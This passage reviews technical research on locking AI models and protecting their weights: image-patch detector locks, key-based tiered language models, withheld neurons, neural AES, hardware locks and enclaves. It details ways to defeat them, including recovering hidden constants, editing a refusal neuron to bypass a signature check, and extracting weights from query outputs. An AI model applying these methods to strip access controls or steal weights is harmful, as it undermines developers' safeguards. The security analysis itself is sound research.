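A false positive is an ordinary image that excites the detector as if it contained the patch. Sutton and colleagues prove two bounds on how often this happens. For the first, let φ(x) be the list of d numbers that reaches the detector from an image x. Let μ be the average of φ(x), V its total variance (the variances of the d numbers added up), and Δ a threshold greater than ‖μ‖, the length of μ. For a randomly drawn detector with weights of total length 1 and a random image,

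P(response > Δ) ≤ V / (2(Δ − ‖μ‖)²) · (d − 1)/(d + 1) · ( Γ(d/2) / Γ((d + 1)/2) )²,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large d, the right-hand side is almost exactly V / (d(Δ − ‖μ‖)²).

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average. A random direction captures on average 1/d of the total variance, so the bound tightens as the number of dimensions d grows. With d = 576 and a threshold that exceeds ‖μ‖ by √V, the typical spread of the data, the false positive rate is at most about 0.17%. Doubling that margin lowers the bound to about 0.04%.

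This bound averages over all the detectors the designer might have drawn. The other bound applies to one particular detector and uses test data. If n of m independent test images are false positives, the rate for new images is at most

1 − max over ε > 0 of ( (m − n)/m − ε ) · ( 1 − 2e^(−2mε²) ).

With no false positives in 2,000 images, the limit is about 4.3%, and with none in 100,000 it is about 0.7%. These limits are cautious estimates rather than guarantees, because an unlucky sample of any finite size might miss a common false positive. In the experiments on detectors alone, no ordinary image activated a detector more strongly than its trigger did.

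Both bounds apply to images that arrive by chance, not to an attacker who looks for a trigger. The designer found the patch by adjusting pixels until the detector fired, and anyone who has the weights and identifies the detector can do the same.

Sutton and colleagues tested the lock on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two object detectors, SSDLite and Faster-RCNN. They drew 40 or 50 random lock detectors for each layer they tried. They plot the locked and unlocked accuracies in graphs and describe unlocked performance as close to the original in every case. Faster-RCNN's unlocked performance dropped the most, apparently because the signal didn't fully cancel the disruptor. A lock detector placed in too early a layer has too few dimensions to be reliable, and one placed too late needs a patch so large that it covers useful parts of the image.

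An object detector needs a different connection, because the part of the network that detects a small object may receive no input from the corner with the patch. Sutton and colleagues send the signal through a block that averages each channel over the whole image, so the signal reaches every position.

### Pruning and fine-tuning the image lock

Sutton and colleagues argue that pruning, which removes neurons or weights that seem unimportant, can't open their lock. Removing the detector leaves the disruptor permanently on, and an attacker can't restore the original constants without knowing the signal strength γ.

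That protection looks weak in the basic version, because γ is a single number. An attacker with the file knows r and w, and each guess for γ gives a candidate r + γw for the original constants b. Since r is large and b is usually small, the attacker can choose the γ that makes the result smallest. In the example above, this gives γ ≈ 5.03 and the constants (−0.11, −0.07, 0.25), which are close enough to b to remove nearly all of the disruption. The weights w are also easy to find, because they point almost exactly opposite to r.

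Sutton and colleagues present the basic version for clarity. In practice, they recommend combining several detectors and disruptors and disguising them, which would make this attack harder. How much harder is unknown, because their experiments use one of each.

They prove that if fine-tuning changes the detector's response by at most δ for every image, the bound on false positives still holds with Δ − ‖μ‖ − δ in place of Δ − ‖μ‖. They expect ordinary fine-tuning to meet this condition and conclude that the lock should persist. But the result covers only accidental unlocking, and an attacker would fine-tune the model specifically to remove the disruption. In a 1,000-class model, the basic disruptor consists of 1,000 constants in the last layer, and a modest number of labelled images would probably be enough to relearn them.

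### Rearranging the weights

In the tiered language models of El Feghali and colleagues, the key is a list of swaps within the network, not part of the input. Some swaps exchange a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. Others exchange two attention heads, the units with which a language model relates words to each other. The smaller of their two models has 180 million parameters and the larger has 650 million. In the smaller model, the key contains 878 neuron swaps and 2 attention-head swaps, which together move about 5% of the parameters.

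A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Their models therefore learn to work in both arrangements from the start, and the training has two stages:

1. **Joint pretraining.** The model learns to predict ordinary English web text in both the public and the keyed arrangement. The movable 5% of the weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, and the other 95% learn from both. The public model can't adjust the movable weights to suit itself, so it learns to rely on them less.
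2. **Private fine-tuning.** The 95% stay fixed. The movable weights learn the private material in the keyed arrangement, and a penalty discourages any change in the public model's predictions.

Pretraining takes twice the usual computation if the keyed arrangement is used in every training step. Using it in one step out of 20 gave nearly the same quality with about 5% more computation than usual. The 180M model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality on public text.

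| Private material | Model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from 400 invented biographies | 180M | All recalled exactly | None recalled |
| Following instructions | 650M | Over 85% win rate | About 15% win rate |
| Spanish text | 650M | Predictions kept improving | No improvement |

These results show a clean separation in normal use. But anyone can download the weights, so El Feghali and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with them.

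### Guessing the arrangement

El Feghali and colleagues tested how well a partly leaked key would work on the 180M model. They applied random portions of the swaps, with 100 draws for each portion size, and measured how many biographical facts the model recalled. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key was in place, then rose steeply.

El Feghali and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of a cryptographic secret, but say that it is no formal guarantee. The number of possible keys is enormous, since describing one for the 180M model takes about 48,000 bits. But an attacker could search for the key one swap at a time instead of guessing whole keys at random. Exact recall would give little guidance, because it stays at zero until almost everything works. However, the keyed arrangement also predicts ordinary English well, so the attacker could keep the swaps that improve those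 predictions. The predictions, like recall, may stay poor until most swaps are right. The team lists a structured search for the key among the attacks it hasn't tested.

The weights also reveal part of the key. After private fine-tuning, the neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. The designers gave a simple detector the number of neurons that the key moves, and it picked that many with the smallest weights. About 54% of its picks were right (an F1 score of about 54%), compared with about 5% for random picks.

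The detector greatly narrows the search, but a real attacker would still have to estimate the size of the key and work out which units are swapped with each other. In a model with three private tiers, only about 33% of the detector's picks were correct, compared with 41% for the best alternative.

### Is the fine-tuning test a fair comparison?

El Feghali and colleagues also tried to unlock their model by fine-tuning it. They gave the attacker 200 of the 400 biographies and no key, then trained the public arrangement on those 200. The model learned them within a few passes but recalled nothing from the other 200, even after 100 passes. They contrast this with password-locked models, which a few demonstrations are enough to unlock.

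The two tests measure different things. A password-locked model shown one correct program learns to write code well in general, and the attacker tests it on new programming problems. The biographies share only their format. The designers drew each person's profession, hobby, salary and age at random, so the model can't infer anything about Bob from learning that Alice is a doctor who earns $83,472. A model that had never seen the second half would also score zero, as two such models did in the same experiment.

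The test is still informative because the keyed model did contain the missing facts. If the fine-tuning had taught it to use the knowledge in its movable weights, it should have produced some of the second half. A plausible reason it didn't is that the tiered model's facts sit in neurons that are in the wrong places, and fine-tuning on other facts doesn't train the model to put them back. In a password-locked model, the hidden skill sits in weights that are already in working order.

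But the experiment doesn't support the claimed contrast, because nobody ran the same attack on both kinds of lock. A fair comparison would need two more tests. One would hide the same 400 biographies behind a password, fine-tune the model on half of them and check whether the rest come out. The other would attack a tiered model that hides a skill. El Feghali and colleagues, who already have models with hidden Spanish and hidden instruction-following, could fine-tune the public arrangement on a few Spanish texts and see whether it learns Spanish faster than a model that never had it. So far, the evidence is that the tiered lock protects unrelated facts against this attack, but nobody has tested whether it protects skills, such as the virology that its designers give as an example.

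### Withholding some of the weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, which removes the 5% of neurons with the largest weights and uses them as the key. One image classifier with 100 classes was 88.9% accurate with the key and 1.0% accurate, the level of random guessing, without it. The highest accuracy an attacker recovered by fine-tuning on 20% of the training data was 28.3%, on Fashion-MNIST. A simple classifier trained from scratch on the same share of that dataset, 12,000 pictures, usually gets more than 80% right, so the low figure is probably due more to a weak attack than to a strong lock.

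### Leaked keys, revocation and scale

| Lock | Key | Who can copy the key | How the owner changes it | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model | String in the prompt | Anyone who sees an authorised prompt | Retrain the model | 7 billion parameters |
| K-OTG | Password, plus a secret on the server | Anyone who sees a password | Retrain a small set of added weights | 3 billion |
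| Detector and disruptor | Patch in the image | Anyone who sees an unlocked image | Edit a few weights | Standard image models |
| Tiered language model | List of swaps | Anyone who has an authorised user's list | Repeat the pretraining | 650 million |
| Withheld neurons | About 5% of the model | Anyone who has those neurons | Retrain those neurons | Standard image and text classifiers |

Passwords and patches leak most easily, because users must send them with every request. The same patch works on every image, so anyone who gets one image carrying the patch can copy it. The list of swaps never appears in a request, but it has to be on the machine that runs the unlocked model. A signature check avoids this problem, because the private key stays on the user's own device.

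Changing the key revokes access only if the owner can also replace every copy of the model. Someone who has kept an old file and its key can go on using both. This holds even for the design by Wang and colleagues, in which updates change only the key and not the locked part of the model, because the old key still restores the old version. An owner who controls every copy can revoke access, but could usually do the same with ordinary login software.

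Changing a key takes the least work in Sutton and colleagues' method. The owner can give every client a separately locked copy without retraining, and can therefore trace a leaked patch to its source. Two clients are very unlikely to get similar detectors, because in 576 dimensions the chance that two random directions have a cosine above 0.3 is below one in 100 billion.

However, separate copies create a new risk because two clients can compare files, and any weights that differ belong to the locks. In the basic version, they can also calculate the original constants exactly. Both copies hide the same b, so r₁ + γ₁w₁ = r₂ + γ₂w₂. For a model with 1,000 classes, this gives 1,000 equations with only γ₁ and γ₂ unknown.

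Changing the key takes much more computation for a tiered model, because the model has to learn the new arrangement during pretraining. Pretraining the 650M-parameter model took about three and a half days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For a large commercial model, replacing a leaked key would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of its development. All users in a tier share the same key, so the developer can't tell from a leaked copy who leaked it.

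Keys are still practical to distribute and use with larger models. The designers estimate that a 5% key for a 100-billion-parameter model would take up about 266 kilobytes, whereas 5% of the model's weights would take up about 10 gigabytes. Rearranging a 30-billion-parameter model took 41 milliseconds on one chip. One model can also support several tiers of access. El Feghali and colleagues gave a 180-million-parameter model three keys, which unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, with almost no effect on its public performance.

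It is less clear whether the separation would hold in a much larger model. El Feghali and colleagues tested languages, instructions and invented biographies because their models were too small to test with sensitive abilities. They warn that larger models may leak in new ways. A more capable public model may also need less help to relearn a restricted skill, and an attacker who can teach it that skill from other sources doesn't need the key.

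## Attackers who hold the weights

An attacker who wants to read other people's encrypted requests needs the decryption key from the model file. One who wants to use a restricted model only needs to disable its authorisation check. A competitor who can only send queries has to obtain the weights first.

### Reading the key

In a natural implementation of AES with a fixed key, an attacker who holds the weights can read the key from the constants of the first XOR neurons, and the protective transformation does not change those constants.

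A designer could merge the XOR and the S-box into one table, T(x) = S(x XOR k), so that no neuron stores a key bit on its own. But the attacker can run that part of the network separately on the input 00000000, which gives S(k). If the result is 11101101, the key byte must be 01010011, the only byte the S-box maps to 11101101.

White-box cryptography tries to hide a key in code that the attacker can read and run. In 2002, Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first white-box version of AES, which runs the cipher as a series of lookup tables and secretly scrambles the values passed between them. Each table applies a random reversible substitution g to its output, and the next table begins by undoing it. The attacker therefore sees g(T(x)) instead of the original output T(x). If g can be any reversible substitution on bytes, one table alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every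 possible key some g would produce the same table.

An attacker can learn more by combining the tables. In 2004, Olivier Billet and colleagues joined the tables of a whole round, which cancelled the scrambling inside the round and left only the scrambling at its input and output. The S-box and the column mixing are public, which limits the possibilities for the remaining scrambling enough that the attacker can solve for it and then for the key. The attack took about 2^30 steps, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

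Later attackers didn't have to understand the design. In 2016, Joppe Bos and colleagues ran white-box programs on random plaintexts and recorded the values that passed through memory. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, they predicted one bit of the S-box output for every plaintext, then looked for a recorded value that tended to agree with the prediction. The right guess stands out because the scrambling leaves a statistical trace of the real values. In a public contest in 2017, designers submitted 94 white-box AES programs and other participants broke all of them, the longest-lasting one after 28 days.

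A designer can build white-box AES out of neurons, since corner functions can represent scrambled tables as well as ordinary ones. The attacks on white-box AES also apply to the neural version. Anyone who runs the network can record every neuron's output without measurement noise, which is ideal for the method of Bos and colleagues.

Hiding the key, even perfectly, does little to stop an attacker who holds the weights. Without finding the key, the attacker can copy the decrypting layers and run them on any request they intercept. Hiding the key helps only if the same key also protects something else, or if the network only encrypts and the attacker wants to decrypt.

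Program obfuscation has a better theoretical basis. In its ideal form, an obfuscated program's code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build it from well-studied assumptions. It hides an AES key as well as any other method could in a program of that size, but doesn't directly guarantee that the key stays hidden. It is also extremely slow. The first implementation, in 2014, took hours to obfuscate a program that only compared a short input with a secret value, a far smaller task than AES.

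### Overwriting the verdict

A signature check has no secret key to steal, but it produces a single yes or no, and someone with the weights file can overwrite that result.

Suppose the verifier outputs v, which is 1 for a valid signature and 0 for an invalid one, and the model's answer y is a number from 0 to 10. The network computes a refusal signal r = ReLU(1 − v) and returns ReLU(y − 10r). The attacker changes one constant, the 1 in the refusal neuron, to 0. The signal becomes ReLU(−v), which is always 0. For y = 7, the results are:

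| Signature | v | r before the edit | Output before | r after the edit | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Invalid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The edit works however strong the signature scheme is. To find the right neuron, the attacker can set each neuron to zero in turn and see whether the network still refuses. This takes at most a million short runs for a network with a million neurons. A designer could make the search longer by adding more checks in different layers, but the attacker could still remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as with a password-locked model.

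Decryption is harder to bypass than an authorisation check because it produces data instead of a yes-or-no result. If the key is not in the file, an attacker cannot supply its 128 bits by changing a constant. If even one key bit is wrong, about half the bits in each block AES decrypts are wrong, so the later layers receive noise.

Someone who wants to ask the model their own question already has the plaintext and can skip the cipher. To prevent unauthorised use of the model itself, the designer has to encrypt something the attacker needs, such as the weights of the later layers. An authorised machine must then receive the key and hold the decrypted weights while the model runs, so the protection depends on that machine's security.

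### How bends reveal the weights

An attacker without the weights file can try to work out the weights from the network's outputs. The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these bends to recover the weights almost exactly.

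Take a network with two inputs that computes

3 · ReLU(2x1 − 4x2 − 2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10).

At the point (1, 0), the sum inside the first neuron is exactly 0, so the neuron is about to switch. The attacker measures how fast the output changes with each input, first with x1 slightly above 1 and then with x1 slightly below:

| Where the attacker measures | Slope along x1 | Slope along x2 |
|---|---|---|
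| x1 slightly above 1 | 7 | −11 |
| x1 slightly below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 6 | −12 |

The second neuron contributes equally to both rows, so it cancels out. Each difference is therefore a weight of the first neuron multiplied by 3, the weight on its output. The attacker doesn't know the 3, but can tell from the ratio of the differences that the two weights are in the proportion 1 to −2. Since the neuron's sum is 0 at (1, 0), the constant on this scale is −1. The attacker has recovered ReLU(x1 − 2x2 − 1), which is the original neuron divided by 2, and the next layer's weights can compensate for that factor.

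To find a bend, the attacker picks a straight line segment in the input space and compares the slopes of the network's output at its two ends. If they differ, there is a bend in between, and repeated halving locates it. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way. Deeper layers are harder because, on average, about half the neurons in the previous layer output 0 at any one point, and the attacker learns nothing there about the weights attached to those neurons. The attacker has to combine partial results from several bends of the same neuron.

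The measurements also don't determine a neuron's sign. For example, ReLU(x1 − 2x2 − 1) and ReLU(−x1 + 2x2 + 1) bend along the same line but are active on opposite sides of it. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). Their main method shifts the input slightly in the direction that affects the chosen neuron most, then in the opposite direction. The output tends to change more when the neuron is active, because an active neuron passes the change through. Comparing the two shifts at 200 points was enough to determine most signs. For a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, finding all the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

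That experiment recovered only the signs and took the rest of the weights as given. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that the existing method for recovering the weights themselves worked only on very shallow networks. They improved the method and carried out the whole attack on deeper trained networks.

### When the network returns only a label

These attacks need the network's exact numerical scores, but many services return only a label such as "dog" or "car". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that labels can be enough. The boundary between two classes is made of flat pieces and changes direction where it meets a neuron's bend. An attacker can follow the boundary by checking the labels of nearby points, and measure the boundary's direction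 before and after each turn.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons. The best earlier attack using only labels had managed four neurons. But part of the new attack was tested with access to the weights. The program for finding signs calculated the direction of the decision boundary from the real weights and used the network's internal values to detect neurons switching on or off. A later demonstration used only labels, but on a small artificial network whose designers had chosen its weights to be mutually perpendicular.

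Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed that the number of queries the label-only attack needs can grow exponentially with the number of layers. One cause is that a neuron in the previous layer may almost never be active where the target neuron bends, so the attacker can rarely detect the weight between them. They address this by recovering such weights from bends in the following layer.

In September 2026, the same team carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. A neuron's weights affect the direction of the boundary only on the side where the neuron is active, so the team could find the signs from data it had already collected. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

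| Attack | Attacker sees | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact scores | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | All weights, with about 3 million queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Exact scores | About 1.2 million parameters, eight hidden layers | Signs only |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 935,370 parameters, four hidden layers | All weights, with internal values used to find the signs |
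| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | About 14,000 parameters, six hidden layers | All but inactive neurons, with about 105 billion queries |

At a thousand queries per second, an online service would need more than three years to answer 105 billion queries. The four-layer networks took about 5 billion queries, or two months at that rate. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than half a million times larger than any network in the last row.

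Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one slow step, grouping the turning points by neuron, and reports extraction several orders of magnitude faster. It also covers LeNet-5, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same weights across an image). *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose layout the attacker doesn't know. Asselineau and colleagues have extended extraction to smooth functions, although Carlini and colleagues had considered reliance on ReLU-like functions the one assumption their 2020 attack could not do without.

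Precision remains a real obstacle. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, the attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional models it studies.

### Defences against extraction

Rounding the scores can hide the tiny differences that the attacker measures. An attacker can get around this by measuring the slopes over longer distances, where the differences are larger, or by using the labels alone.

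*Train to Defend* (2025) proposes training pairs of neurons to have similar weights, in the hope that they switch at the same time and blur each other's bends. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that similar neurons often still switch separately. The defence had worked mainly by causing errors in the step that groups measurements by neuron. That step matched two measurements if enough of their weights were in the same proportion.

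Suppose one measurement gives the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and another gives (2, 4, 6, −10). The first three weights of the second are double those of the first, so a rule that requires only three matches would merge two different neurons. Wu and colleagues instead look for a single scale that fits all the weights, which does not exist here. On six protected networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, this change raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100%.

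Shamir's claim that the protective transformation shields every weight in a network, not only the key bits, is partly right. If the transformation surrounds the whole network and the arithmetic is exact, the inner layers receive only bits whenever the output is visible. Every bend an attacker can observe in the output then comes from the protective layers, whose formulas are public.

However, the proof doesn't cover what binary queries reveal, and they can reveal a lot about an ordinary network. Suppose the network computes w1x1 + … + wnxn + b and outputs the result in bits. An all-zero query gives b, and a query with a single 1 gives b plus one weight, so n + 1 binary queries reveal b and all the weights.

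Hidden neurons are harder to recover this way, and some can't be recovered. In the earlier example, 2x1 − 4x2 − 2 is never positive when both inputs are bits, so the first neuron never switches on. An attacker doesn't need to recover it, because a copy of the network without it gives the same answers on bits.

### Networks whose inputs are not bits

The transformation as it stands can't protect an ordinary image classifier, because the protected classifier would output all zeros for nearly every photograph. A single pixel with a brightness between 1/3 and 2/3 makes MASK at least 1, which sets the whole output to zero. Ten almost black pixels at 0.04 have the same effect, because together they give a MASK of 1.2.

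The designer could instead send each pixel as eight bits and let the first inner layer add them up into a brightness. The classifier would then accept photographs again, but an attacker could also choose any of the 256 brightness levels using only binary queries. That may be enough to find bends. Suppose a score is 5.0 at level 100, 5.1 at level 101, 5.75 at level 103 and 6.15 at level 104. If there is only one bend between levels 100 and 104, it lies where the line through the first two points meets the line through the last two. That is level 101.5, so the attacker has located the bend exactly even though they can only send whole-number levels.

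This works as long as the bends are a few levels apart, which is more likely in a small network. With more bits per input, that restriction disappears. If every input is a 64-bit number, binary queries are precise enough for the 2020 attack, and the transformation doesn't stop it. Shamir's claim therefore doesn't hold in general for networks that work on images, sound or measurements.

It also fails if the designer protects only the decrypting layers and puts an ordinary model behind them. An attacker who knows that a certain ciphertext decrypts to the bits b can raise one of the ciphertext's zeros to δ ≤ 1/3. The cipher still decrypts the block to b, but MASK lowers every 1 to t = 1 − 3δ, so the model receives t·b. By changing δ, the attacker can vary t smoothly and look for bends in the model's output.

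For example, suppose a neuron in the model computes ReLU(3b1 + b2 − 2). With b = (1, 0), it switches at t = 2/3, so the first weight is 1/t = 1.5 times the size of the constant. With b = (1, 1), it switches at t = 1/2, so the two weights add up to 2 times the constant, and the second must be 0.5 times the constant. Both ratios are correct. An authorised user knows many decrypted messages and could repeat this for every input if the model returns detailed enough scores. The designer can prevent this by placing the protective layers around the whole network.

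### Keeping the key in hardware

A key left out of the file has to be stored where the attacker can't read it. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the chip that runs the model. It assumes that the attacker has all the published weights and can query an unlocked copy, but can't read the key or run their own models on the chip.

The lock works in one layer of a language model:

1. The designer picks neurons that produce unusually large values, because language models depend heavily on a few of these.
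2. A fixed rotation mixes the values of these neurons, so that each part of the key matters about equally.
3. The chip shuffles the mixed values in groups of 16, in an order set by the key.
4. The designer rearranges the weights of the next layer to match, so that the right shuffle gives the original answers.

A circuit of 56 switches can put 16 values in any order, and each switch takes one key bit, so the lock uses 3.5 key bits per neuron. Locking 2,048 neurons takes 7,168 key bits and adds less than 0.1% to the computation. In tests on four models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, wrong keys made the models unusable.

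The attack tests are less reassuring. Li and colleagues tried to recover the order of the locked neurons by adjusting a guess until the model's answers matched those of an unlocked copy. The best attempt placed 86% of the neurons correctly when 256 were locked, but no attempt placed more than 38% correctly when 8,192 were locked. Each attempt ran for two hours on a workstation with one graphics chip, far less computing power than a serious attacker could use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked block from the model's answers.

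The lock also depends on the shuffled values never leaving the chip. All the earlier layers are public, so an attacker can calculate the values that go into the shuffle and could work out the shuffle by comparing them with the values that come out. The ban on running other models matters because a modified model could output the shuffled values.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) derives the key from the device itself. One version counts how many clock cycles a graphics chip needs for a series of additions. The count has at most 20 bits, so an attacker could try all of the roughly one million values. Different cards can also have the same count, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 do. A stronger version uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory, which give enough random bits for an AES key. Clifford and colleagues say that none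 of their methods provides security on its own, and they exclude attackers who have physical access to the authorised device.

A trusted enclave offers broader protection. It is a part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory, out of reach of the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program it is running, and the model's developer sends the decryption key only after checking that statement. An enclave can hold the whole model, so the attacker can't read the key or edit the gate. In the comparison by Clifford and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and H200 support enclaves, while the older A100 and the chips from AMD, Google and others don't.

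### Side channels

A chip that keeps its key out of the file can still leak it through power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Neural AES looks particularly exposed. In its S-box, built from 1,024 neurons, the number of active neurons equals the number of ones in the output byte. If active neurons use more power, someone who measures the chip's power use gets the quantity that standard power attacks on AES rely on. They can then test all 256 values of each key byte, much as Bos and colleagues did with memory values, and the protective layers don't prevent this.

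Ordinary weights are harder to read from power measurements than key bits because a weight can take many more values. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* finds that recovering weights this way is harder than earlier work suggested. But an attacker can combine measurements with queries. The same paper describes a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic emissions to tell whether individual ReLUs are active. This helps to extract networks with more complicated layouts.

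Li and colleagues argue, without reporting measurements, that their locked chip resists such attacks because it goes through the same steps whatever the key is. This rules out differences in timing but not in power use, since the key determines which values travel along which wires.

Enclaves have failed against physical attackers. In October 2025, TEE.fail placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and TEE.fail used these repeats to recover the keys that Intel's enclaves use to sign statements that they are genuine. An attacker with a stolen signing key can pose as a genuine enclave, and the developer's software will send them the model's decryption key.
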